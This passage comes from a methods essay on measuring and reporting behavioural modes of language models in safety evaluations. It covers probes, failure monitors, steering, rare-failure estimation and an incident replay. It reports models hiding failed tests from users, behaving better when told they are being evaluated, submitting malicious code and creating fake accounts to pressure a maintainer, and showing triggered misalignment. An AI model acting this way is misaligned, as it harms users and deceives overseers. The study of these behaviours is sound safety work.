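| Activations predict the mode | The activations contain nothing useful about the outcome |
| They predict it better than the text so far | A classifier that reads the text would do as well |
| They do so among samples of one prompt | The classifier only recognises prompts that often lead to the mode |
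| Changing them changes the modes' shares | The model does not use the information |
| The same pattern works on other prompts | The pattern belongs to one prompt's wording |

To look for an internal state behind a mode, researchers usually train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's activations. Probes often predict behaviour fairly well, but simpler methods may too. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. Its AUROC was about 0.76, compared with 0.60 for a classifier based on the chain of thought. But the entropy of the model's outputs reached 0.73, and with only 135 families of problems, the probe's lead over entropy could easily be chance (95% interval for the difference: −0.07 to +0.14).

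Because activations are computed from the text, a probe that outperforms a text classifier shows only that the activations make the information easier to extract. Branching uses the model itself to estimate the true probability of each outcome given the text, and no probe can predict the outcome better than those true probabilities.

Probes can also find the right answer indirectly. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to decode the path that a model had not chosen in a simple symbolic world. The planned test failed. The probe got 2% of the paired cases right, while a baseline that used the text and the observed choice got 19.5%. Later analysis showed that identifying the chosen path could reveal the unchosen one by elimination, so even a successful probe might not have found a representation of the unchosen path. Sion also warns that a failed probe is evidence only about that probe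 and the cases it covered.

### Prediction across tasks and within one task

The most common mistake is to pool different prompts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within each task, because all ten runs of a task have the same score.

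The pooled figure is a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = w × AUROC(within) + (1 − w) × AUROC(across)

The weight w is the share of all pairs of one failed and one successful run in which both runs come from the same task. It was below 0.07% in the collections where Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report it, so prediction within tasks had almost no effect on the pooled score.

One collection contained 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models. Here "within a task" means that the model was also the same:

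| What the predictor used | AUROC, pooled | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the same model's other runs on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Task description and software project | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| The agent's first five turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| The agent's first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The predictor that scored 0.945 used only the recorded results of other attempts, without any data from the run or the text of the task. A high pooled score can therefore come entirely from differences in difficulty between tasks. Published failure monitors often report pooled scores between 0.85 and 0.94.

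Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors reached a within-task AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.55. One released monitor, EarlyEval, can make a prediction before the agent acts. At that stage, its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 on runs by a large Qwen coding model, but its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500, as it must be when every run of a task gives the monitor the same input. After one step, the within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52.

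Activations did no better at predicting the outcome. Two open models had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times, and the researchers trained linear probes on activations from the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. The average AUROC within tasks was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The method could detect a strong signal, since the probes identified the software project almost perfectly and a test feature containing the outcome gave an AUROC of 1. For one of the models, the data ruled out values above roughly 0.55.

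These results are strong evidence against an early internal state that marks a run for failure and that a linear probe can read. They do not rule out a state that forms later. In the Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the AUROC for predicting failure from the agent's behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict in weaker models. Across 17 models on another set of tasks, the AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Runs can also fail in many unrelated ways, so a single recurring behaviour, such as hiding a failed test, might be easier to detect.

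A low AUROC can also mean that the outcome is not yet determined. Suppose that after five turns half of the runs have a 40% chance of failing and the other half a 60% chance. Even a probe that predicted those chances perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.60. Branching can estimate this maximum, and the evaluator should compare the probe's AUROC with it rather than with 1.

The same test for refusals requires many samples of one prompt, all cut at the same number of tokens. The evaluator trains the probe on some samples and tests it on others. If the test set contains R refusals and C other responses, the standard error of the AUROC under pure chance is

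√[(R + C + 1) / (12RC)]

With 20 refusals and 80 other responses, the standard error of the AUROC under the null hypothesis is 0.07, so an AUROC of 0.60 could easily be chance. With 100 refusals and 400 other responses, the standard error is 0.03, and an AUROC of 0.60 would be significant.

The cut should also be at a fixed number of tokens or turns, not at a fraction of the finished response. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published monitor and found that its AUROC was 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text. Locating the quarter point requires knowing the run's final length, which itself helps to predict failure.

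### Commitment before the answer appears

Several 2026 studies measured when a model's answer becomes stable. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the chains of thought of three open reasoning models after each sentence and forced an immediate answer. Confidence usually rose sharply at one sentence. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The sharp rise came after 13% to 23% of the chain for a Gemma model and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the task.

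To check that the text before the jump mattered more, the researchers changed a fifth of the numbers in the chains, either before or after the jump. GPT-OSS 20B kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison is biased towards a higher figure for the later changes, because the model could still read the intact reasoning before the jump.

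The paper describes the confidence values as strongly bimodal, with most near either the level without reasoning or the level after the full chain. This is partly because the data were rescaled so that every chain starts at 0 and ends at 1. The analysis also included only chains that improved the answer and raised confidence by at least 0.5. Real jumps in confidence probably account for much of the gap between the two levels, but these choices make it look cleaner.

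They trained probes to read the stage of commitment from activations on one set of mathematics problems, then tested them on harder mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. The probes detected commitment in 69% to 99% of chains, but with a median delay of up to 47% of the chain. This is good evidence that the pattern transfers between tasks. It is weaker evidence that activations improve on the text, because the main comparison was with stopping at a fixed fraction of the chain.

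Commitment looked more gradual in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026). GPT-OSS 20B moved through a small grid to fetch a key and reach a goal, and the researchers forced it to choose a direction at several points during its reasoning. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35% to 92%. It rose almost as much in the parts of the reasoning before the model had named any candidate move, so the model was not simply repeating a choice it had already written down. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

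Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, reports a small study that used one question, whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Qwen3 8B almost always recommended walking, which leaves the car behind. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to interpret the first model's state just before the recommendation. It gave the answer "walk" in 15 of 22 samples, compared with 17% of readings from unrelated text. But it also gave "walk" in five of the six samples that went on to recommend driving, so the activations seemed to reflect the first model's usual answer rather than the one the sample would give. The method is also fragile. While the first model was writing its recommendation, the second model identified it in 11 of 16 samples with one wording of the question, but in only two with another.

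All these results are compatible with the argument from identical activations, because the researchers either took their readings after the model had sampled some text or compared different problems. The results show that a preference can form before the answer is visible, but not that the samples divide into distinct states.

### Clusters of activations

Clustering the activations is a more direct way to look for distinct states. Okcu and colleagues averaged GPT-OSS 20B's activations over each of 153,622 sentences of reasoning, then used k-means to group a sample of 25,000 into 12 clusters. They compared the clusters with labels for what each sentence did, such as reading the grid or working out a move. The normalised mutual information between clusters and labels was 0.131, on a scale where 0 means the groupings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

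The clusters therefore matched the meaning of the sentences only weakly. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, which GPT-OSS 20B produced itself. Their precision against human labels ranged from 32% to 91% across categories. Still, the clusters were not arbitrary, since one contained 14% of the sentences at which the model settled on a move but only 6% of comparable sentences from the same decisions.

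The study clustered sentences rather than whole responses, so it does not test for behavioural modes directly. Clusters of activations need the same checks as clusters of text before an evaluator treats them as internal states. For example, when Okcu and colleagues used HDBSCAN instead of k-means, it classed 77% of the sentences as noise.

### Changing the activations

Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information a probe detects. Jalal-Kamali's experiment from the first section intervened in two ways, by adding a direction to the activations and by removing it. Removal is the better test of whether an existing mode depends on the state, because adding the direction strongly enough can produce behaviour that the model would never show by itself. Repeating the intervention with a random direction of equal size controls for general disruption.

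Okcu and colleagues found that inserting text influenced the model much more than editing its activations. When they inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the preferred move changed to that choice in every case where the model gave its eventual move less than a 70% probability. It still changed in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10% of cases.

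They then edited the activations of up to the last 12 reasoning tokens, where a probe could read how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations in that stretch with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. This is evidence that information a probe can read need not control behaviour. The test was limited, however, because the probe measured how decided the model was, whereas the edits were meant to change which move it preferred. The edits also left the earlier reasoning intact, so the model could still draw on it.

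Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with arithmetic verdicts. Within one prompt format, a linear readout recovered the model's preference between two verdicts with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, but the correlation fell to about 0.4 when they applied the readout to a new wording. Steering moved the preference slightly and rarely changed the final verdict.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) emphasises that an intervention can succeed on one prompt and fail on another. It describes a classifier that uses the activations of the first few tokens to predict whether steering will work, with moderate success on new concepts (an F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect). An evaluator should therefore test several prompts before deciding whether a state controls a mode.

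Even successful steering may work through the text, because once the first few words change, they can keep the output in a mode without the altered activations. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) separates the effect of the text from that of the activations. Researchers steered OLMo-2-32B towards positive activations while it described one of the options in a later choice. The descriptions became more positive, and the model favoured that option more even when it reread them without steering, so the text alone was enough to influence the choice.

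The researchers then took descriptions written without steering and altered only the activations that the model stored while processing them. The model's choice still shifted, so a state that the text does not reveal can influence a model's behaviour. In ordinary sampling, though, nobody alters the stored activations, so they follow from the text. The experiment therefore does not show that natural modes depend on hidden states.

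### The shared direction behind emergent misalignment

The strongest case for an internal state behind a mode comes from models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data. Such models can start giving stereotypically evil answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that different versions of this training lead to the same linear representation of general misalignment, a shared direction in the activations, and that they could control the misaligned behaviour by intervening on that direction.

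This finding passes two demanding tests: the intervention affects behaviour, and the same pattern recurs across differently trained models. Soligo and colleagues also explain why training tends to produce this pattern. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task if training penalises it for changing its outputs more generally. But learning to misbehave in general fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance.

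Even so, a shared direction does not show that aligned and misaligned samples of one prompt are in different states. Further training may shift the activations in the same way in every sample, raising the chance of a misaligned answer from, say, 0% to 20%. Which answers are misaligned would then depend on the sampled tokens. Before the first token is sampled, all samples of the prompt have the same activations, so any shift must be the same in every sample.

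Inoculation prompting means adding an instruction during training that asks for an unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction. Other system prompts can still bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses activations at the last token of the prompt to predict how often each system prompt does so. It does not predict the outcome of individual samples. The next section explains why misalignment that appears only in certain contexts matters for estimating risk.

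### Distinct states or one distribution with several outcomes

Two views can explain why a model refuses in some samples and complies in others. On the distinct-states view, different openings lead the model into one of a few internal states, which then governs the rest of the response. On the other view, the model has one distribution with several outcomes. Each token changes the probabilities of later ones, and some sequences happen to end in refusal, but refusals share no internal pattern beyond what their shared wording produces.

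The views agree about much of the evidence that researchers usually report:

| Test | Distinct states | One distribution with several outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations before the first token | Same in every sample | Same in every sample |
| Prediction across different prompts | Can be accurate | Can be accurate |
| Branching curve that settles early | Expected | Possible, if the opening words determine the rest |
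| Samples of one prompt with different openings | Activations fall into a few groups that match the modes | Activations vary with the wording, without such groups |
| Activations moved between samples, text unchanged | The mode often follows the activations | The mode mostly follows the text |
| Same pattern on unrelated prompts | Predicts and controls the mode there too | Works mainly where the wording is similar |

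The results on agents and the grid world fit the single-distribution view better, at least for early activations. The shared direction for misalignment fits the distinct-states view better on the last test, but it could also be a common shift in probabilities. Each view may be right about some modes, or about some stages of a single response.

An experiment on refusals could test whether a mode comes from a distinct internal state or from the text already written. The evaluator would sample responses to one prompt, stop each soon after it has settled into refusing or complying, and pair refusing and complying openings with the most similar wording. Replacing the stored activations of a complying sample with those of its refusing pair, while leaving the visible text unchanged, would show whether the continuation follows the activations or the text. Making the same replacement between two complying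 samples would show how much the procedure itself disrupts the output. A distinct state would be the better explanation if refusals became much more common only when the activations came from a refusing sample, and if the same activation pattern also caused refusals on unrelated prompts.

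## Estimating and reporting modes in a safety evaluation

Many safety decisions don't need that experiment, because they depend only on how often a mode appears and under which conditions. That frequency is still hard to estimate if the evaluator tests each prompt only once, if the mode is rare, or if it appears only on untested prompts.

### Verdicts that change when the test is repeated

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, and a judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. A single response matched the majority label of the 20 in 92.4% of cases, and a majority vote of three responses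 matched it in 95.0%. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt.

The share of prompts whose label changes is a fragile measure. A change from refusal to partial help counts, even if the model never fully complies. Judge errors also add up over 20 responses. If a model always refused and the judge mislabelled 1% of responses at random, the label would still change on 18% of prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with another. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, which are less worrying than requests for help with violence.

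Agreement with the majority label is also the wrong target for a rare mode. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 20% of samples. The majority label is refusal, which a single sample matches 80% of the time and a majority vote of three samples matches 90% of the time. The vote therefore misses the harmful mode more often than a single sample does. Flagging the prompt if any of the three responses is compliant would detect the mode 49% of the time.

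*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow and repeated testing on 90 prompts from a safety benchmark. With three samples per prompt at temperature 0, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With 100 samples per prompt at the same temperature, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%, respectively.

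Repetition alone cannot explain this contrast, because extra samples make an average more precise without changing its expected value. Applying the benchmark's scoring rule to the labels from the 100-sample test gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, well below the original scores. With 270 responses per model in the shallow test, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.03. Something else probably differed between the two tests, such as how the judge applied its rubric. Repetition can still show how failures are spread across prompts, and all four models in the study had fewer failure-free prompts in the 100-sample test.

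The definition of failure also matters a great deal:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent responses. The judge's definition of incoherence included cut-off text, so a length limit could account for some of them. If evaluators report the modes separately, readers can decide which ones matter for their own use.

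Broadwater estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, which gives 19,504 per 100,000 queries for Gemma. The multiplication is valid even if failures are correlated, although correlation makes the actual number less predictable. The larger limitation is that the rate applies only to users who ask the same mix of questions as the test, which contained only risky ones.

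### Estimating modes too rare to sample directly

Some modes appear only after thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always took the most likely token, and at least one harmful response to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request at a temperature of 1. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These figures depend on an extremely accurate judge, since one false alarm per 10,000 responses would flag 63% of requests even if every response were safe.

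Drawing 10,000 samples for every prompt is expensive, and several methods need fewer. They answer different questions:

| Question | Method | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this prompt produce the behaviour? | Importance sampling or logit extrapolation | The model's weights and a less safe version of the model |
| How risky is the worst of many new prompts likely to be? | Extrapolation from the upper tail | Risk estimates for a sample of similar prompts |
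| What share of prompts leads to a given severity? | Sequential Monte Carlo | Responses and a graded measure of severity |
| How much of the model's behaviour has not appeared yet? | Good–Turing estimate | Samples sorted into kinds |

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference. If p is the original model, q is the unsafe version, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

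p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)

Suppose one opening token determines whether a response is harmful, and its probability is 0.1% in the original model and 50% in the unsafe version. Every harmful sample from the unsafe version then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 250 of 500 such samples are harmful, the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 500 = 0.1%, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Direct sampling would need about 500,000 samples for the same precision.

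Real savings are much smaller, because the weight is a product over all the tokens in a response. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% at each of 200 tokens, all in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 52. A few samples with large weights can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing only the first few tokens from the unsafe version and the rest from the original model, so the later tokens cancel out of the weight. This should work best when the first few tokens determine the mode, as they do in many refusals.

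They created the unsafe version by adding a direction to the model's activations, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the direction's strength and the switching point. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The main assumption is that the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harm as the original. If half of the original model's harmful responses are of a kind that the unsafe version almost never produces, 500 samples will usually miss that kind, and the estimate will be about half the true value.

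The evidence is also weaker for the rarest behaviours. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests that produced no harmful response. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the measured rate for the remaining requests is about 58% too high on average. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

#### Extrapolating from a less safe model

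In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a series of models between a safe one and an unsafe one. They mix the two models' logits, the scores that a language model converts into token probabilities:

z(α) = α × z(original) + (1 − α) × z(unsafe)

The mixed model is the unsafe model at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. They measure how often it complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common enough to count. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extend it to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.5, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.9, the predicted rate for the original model is about 0.03%.

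They observed this straight line in their data, and it is reasonable to expect one when a single token decides the outcome, because the log-odds between two tokens are exactly linear in α and, for rare outcomes, almost equal to the log probability. But the line can fail if there are two routes to the behaviour. Suppose one route depends on the refusal mechanism and falls to one in a million at α = 1, while the other stays at 1 in 10,000 at every α. With 100 samples at each value of α, the evaluator will probably see only the first route and underestimate the rate at α = 1 a hundredfold.

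They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a version of it without the internal direction that produces refusals. They took prompts with which the original model never complied in 100 samples, and tried to predict which would produce compliance within 100,000. Their method matched the accuracy of direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. It also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew directly from the unsafe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. They measured performance by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the estimates, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would have done equally well. The result is therefore better evidence that the method ranks prompts correctly than that it estimates rates accurately.

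#### Extrapolating from the upper tail

The harm rate measured on one prompt does not predict the highest rate among a million prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If 1% of the tested prompts exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is about 63%.

To estimate risk beyond the riskiest prompt tested, the evaluator has to assume how the tail continues. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, 100 have a harm probability above one in a million and ten have one above one in 100,000. If the share of prompts keeps falling tenfold for each tenfold rise in probability, about one prompt in 100,000 will have a harm probability above 1%.

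Jones and colleagues' *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes such forecasts using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. As Angell and colleagues explain, the method needs a harm probability for each tested prompt, and estimating it by direct sampling required too much computation. Jones and colleagues therefore used the probability that the model would produce one handwritten harmful response word for word. Pernice and Aranguri add that the pattern in the tail may reflect differences between prompts more than variation among responses to a single prompt.

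Angell and colleagues replaced the handwritten response with their own estimates. They had 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, or 7,725 prompts. They used 30% of the prompts to forecast the worst case among the rest and found that the forecasts were accurate. They describe splitting the prompts at random, which would usually put paraphrases of the same request on both sides and make the forecast easier than it would be for new requests.

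The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that the tail continues smoothly. A separate group of prompts that trigger the behaviour would break the second assumption, so the forecast is least reliable when the risk is multimodal.

#### Climbing towards severe behaviour

Eshra and colleagues, who studied overlong and repetitive responses, divide a rare event into several less rare steps. They draw 1,000 prompts, keep the tenth with the most severe responses, and generate variations that are at least as severe. They repeat this until enough responses reach the target. Each step contributes a factor of 0.1, so the estimate is

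p̂ = 0.1ᵐ × (share of the last set that reaches the target)

where m is the number of completed steps. For highly repetitive responses from Qwen3 14B, three steps and a final share of 41% gave 0.001 × 0.41, or about 0.04%. This took 3,700 responses, among which direct sampling would have found only one or two cases. In the four settings where they compared the two methods, the averages agreed within the uncertainty of direct sampling.

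The method requires intermediate responses that lead towards the severe cases. These exist for length and repetition, but a model that either refuses or helps fully may produce none. The method is therefore better suited to heavy tails than to separate modes.

Their probabilities also apply to artificial prompts, built by using a second model to convert random numbers into tokens. Changing the second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. They describe their estimates as controlled reference measures rather than rates to expect in deployment.

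#### Behaviour that has not appeared yet

All these methods require the evaluator to know which behaviour to look for. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, instead estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all kinds of response that have not yet appeared:

missing mass ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of samples and N₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. The formula works because kinds rare enough to appear only once are similar to those that narrowly failed to appear. More precisely, a kind with probability p appears exactly once in N samples with probability Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Summing this over all kinds and dividing by N gives the expected missing mass after N − 1 samples.

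Suppose 1,000 responses contain three common kinds, two that appear twice and four that appear once. The estimated missing mass is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. An approximate standard error is √(N₁ + 2N₂) / N, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. This gives 0.28 percentage points, so the missing mass could be close to zero or almost 1%.

The estimate assumes independent samples and depends on how finely the evaluator sorts them into kinds. If every different wording counts as a new kind, N₁ equals N and the estimate is 100%. The estimate also doesn't show whether the missing responses are harmful. For one named behaviour that has not appeared, the rule of three gives a more useful upper limit on its rate.

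### Modes that the test prompts never reach

No number of samples can reveal a mode that the tested prompts do not trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) created such modes by fine-tuning models on narrowly harmful data, which can cause the emergent misalignment described in the previous section. As remedies, they tried mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

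In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, each sampled 100 times. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. At that rate, 33 samples of the fishing question would have a 95% chance of revealing this mode, which did not appear in 800 samples of the standard questions.

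Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Training GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code reduced the rate with this system prompt to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

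Some models had learned to answer as Hitler when a question included a particular formatting instruction, and inoculation prompting changed which prompts triggered this behaviour. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. After training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models rarely or never did so when they had no system prompt. Restoring that system prompt raised the rate to almost 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters produced the behaviour in many samples. Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour.

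The remedies may still be useful, because they often removed misalignment on ordinary prompts and sometimes reduced it on prompts with the trigger. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own responses instead of another model's, the rate of misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and none appeared with similar or opposite prompts. The experiments are artificial, and the researchers knew which triggers to try because they had chosen the training data. An outside evaluator rarely has this knowledge, but a developer can search the training data for unusual formats and subjects and include them in the tests.

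Ordinary rewording can also change how often a model responds harmfully. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would respond harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million samples. Their estimate for the riskiest of 25 paraphrases was 19%. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be somewhat too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful responses after fewer samples.

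The overall rate of misaligned answers is the average of the rates in all contexts, weighted by how often users create each context. If 0.1% of conversations resembled the fishing question and 8.7% of those produced a misaligned answer, there would be 87 such answers per million conversations, but a test without fishing questions would have found none. When a test finds no misaligned answers, the evaluator should therefore report that the upper limit on the rate applies only to the tested prompts.

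### Replaying an incident under changed conditions

After a harmful mode has appeared, the evaluator can recreate the situation, change one condition at a time and measure how the mode's share of outputs changes. A 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows what such a replay can reveal.

In July 2026, agents that the UK AISI was testing on a cybersecurity challenge acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted. AISI's *Incident Report* records unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the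 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, which leaves 1 of 79 for the other models. The pooled rate of 8% is therefore a poor estimate both for Mythos 5, whose rate was 21%, and for the other models, whose combined rate was about 1%.

For Mythos 5, the rate is 21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35%. This rate counts all unsanctioned actions, not just attacks as serious as the one on the software project. The runs had internet access and no cyber safeguards, and they all used the same challenge, so the figure does not estimate how often the model would behave this way for ordinary users.

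Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation as a simulation. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence against the explanation that it attacked because it believed nobody real would be harmed. An evaluator can test this kind of explanation further by stating in the scenario that the target is a real person outside the test and checking whether the attack rate falls.

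Models from several companies showed similar problems, which were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning includes a claim that nothing is real. This seems right, because that claim may be an excuse for the attack rather than its cause.

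The evaluator chose the replayed scenario because something had gone wrong in it, so its failure rate will usually be higher than the rate across similar scenarios.

### A worked report

A complete report gives the scope of the evaluation, the modes and their shares, the conditions that change them, the artefacts the evaluator has ruled out, the evidence for an internal state, and the expected number of occurrences in deployment. The following invented example uses the earlier case of a coding agent that sometimes hides a failed test from the user.

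#### Scope and modes

The evaluator draws 300 tasks that end with a failed test at random from a month of user logs. The agent attempts each task five times in fresh sessions, spread over ten days, with the settings that users get. The evaluator defined the modes beforehand from a separate set of runs.

| Mode | Runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the failure | 1,350 | 90.0% | 87.6–91.9% |
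| Asks the user what to do | 99 | 6.6% | 5.0–8.6% |
| Hides the failure | 45 | 3.0% | 2.0–4.5% |
| Unclear | 6 | 0.4% | 0.1–1.2% |

The 45 runs with a hidden failure came from 27 tasks: 14 tasks with one such run, nine with two, three with three and one with four. If every task had the same 3% rate, about 42 tasks would have been affected. The intraclass correlation is about 0.24 and the design effect is about 2, so the 1,500 runs are equivalent to about 750 independent ones. The evaluator uses 750 as the sample size for all the intervals and calculates them with the Wilson method, a standard choice for small proportions. Treating the runs as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of 2.3% to 4.0% for hidden failures.

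#### Conditions that change the share

The evaluator repeats all 1,500 runs under each of four other conditions:

| Change | Runs that hide the failure | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says that this is an evaluation | 15 (1.0%) | −2.0 (−3.4 to −0.6) |
| Prompt says that the release is due today | 90 (6.0%) | +3.0 (+0.9 to +5.1) |
| Another provider, two weeks later | 41 (2.7%) | −0.3 (−2.0 to +1.4) |
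| Temperature 1, top-p off | 48 (3.2%) | +0.2 (−1.6 to +2.0) |

The first two differences remain significant after correcting for four comparisons.

#### Artefacts

The last two rows of the table are evidence against a faulty server or an effect of the decoding settings, although the intervals do not rule out a moderate effect. No run reached the length limit. Pooling tasks did not create the split, because all 27 affected tasks also had runs in which the agent did not hide the failure.

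The judge model flagged 58 runs, and human readers confirmed 45 of them as failures. The readers also checked 300 unflagged runs, one from each task, and found no failures. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could still be failures, so the true failure rate among the 1,500 runs could be close to 4%.

#### Evidence for an internal state

The evaluator draws 500 new runs of one affected task, and the agent hides the failure in 60. Branching from ten of these runs shows that the first sentence after the test result usually settles the outcome. A probe trained on other runs predicts the outcome from the activations just before that sentence with an AUROC of 0.56. Chance would give 0.50 with a standard error of 0.04, so this is weak evidence at best that the activations predict the outcome. The evaluator has not swapped activations between runs to test whether they cause it.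 The evaluator should therefore report that the agent has a distinct mode of hiding failures, but that nobody has established an internal state behind it.

#### Expected occurrences

If 100,000 user tasks a month end with a failed test, the agent will hide about 3,000 of those failures, with an interval from 2,000 to 4,500. The estimate would have been only 1,000 using the rate from the runs described as an evaluation. The interval covers sampling error but not errors by the judge or changes in what users ask.

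The agent never deleted a user's files in the 1,500 runs. If deletion is as concentrated in certain tasks as hidden failures are, the upper limit on its rate is 0.4%, or 400 cases a month. That is too many to dismiss for such a harmful action, so the evaluator should use a method for rare modes or test for deletion separately. Three of the unclear runs each showed a behaviour seen in no other run, which gives a missing mass of about 0.2%, or 200 tasks a month with behaviour that the evaluation did not find.

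### Which decisions depend on an internal state

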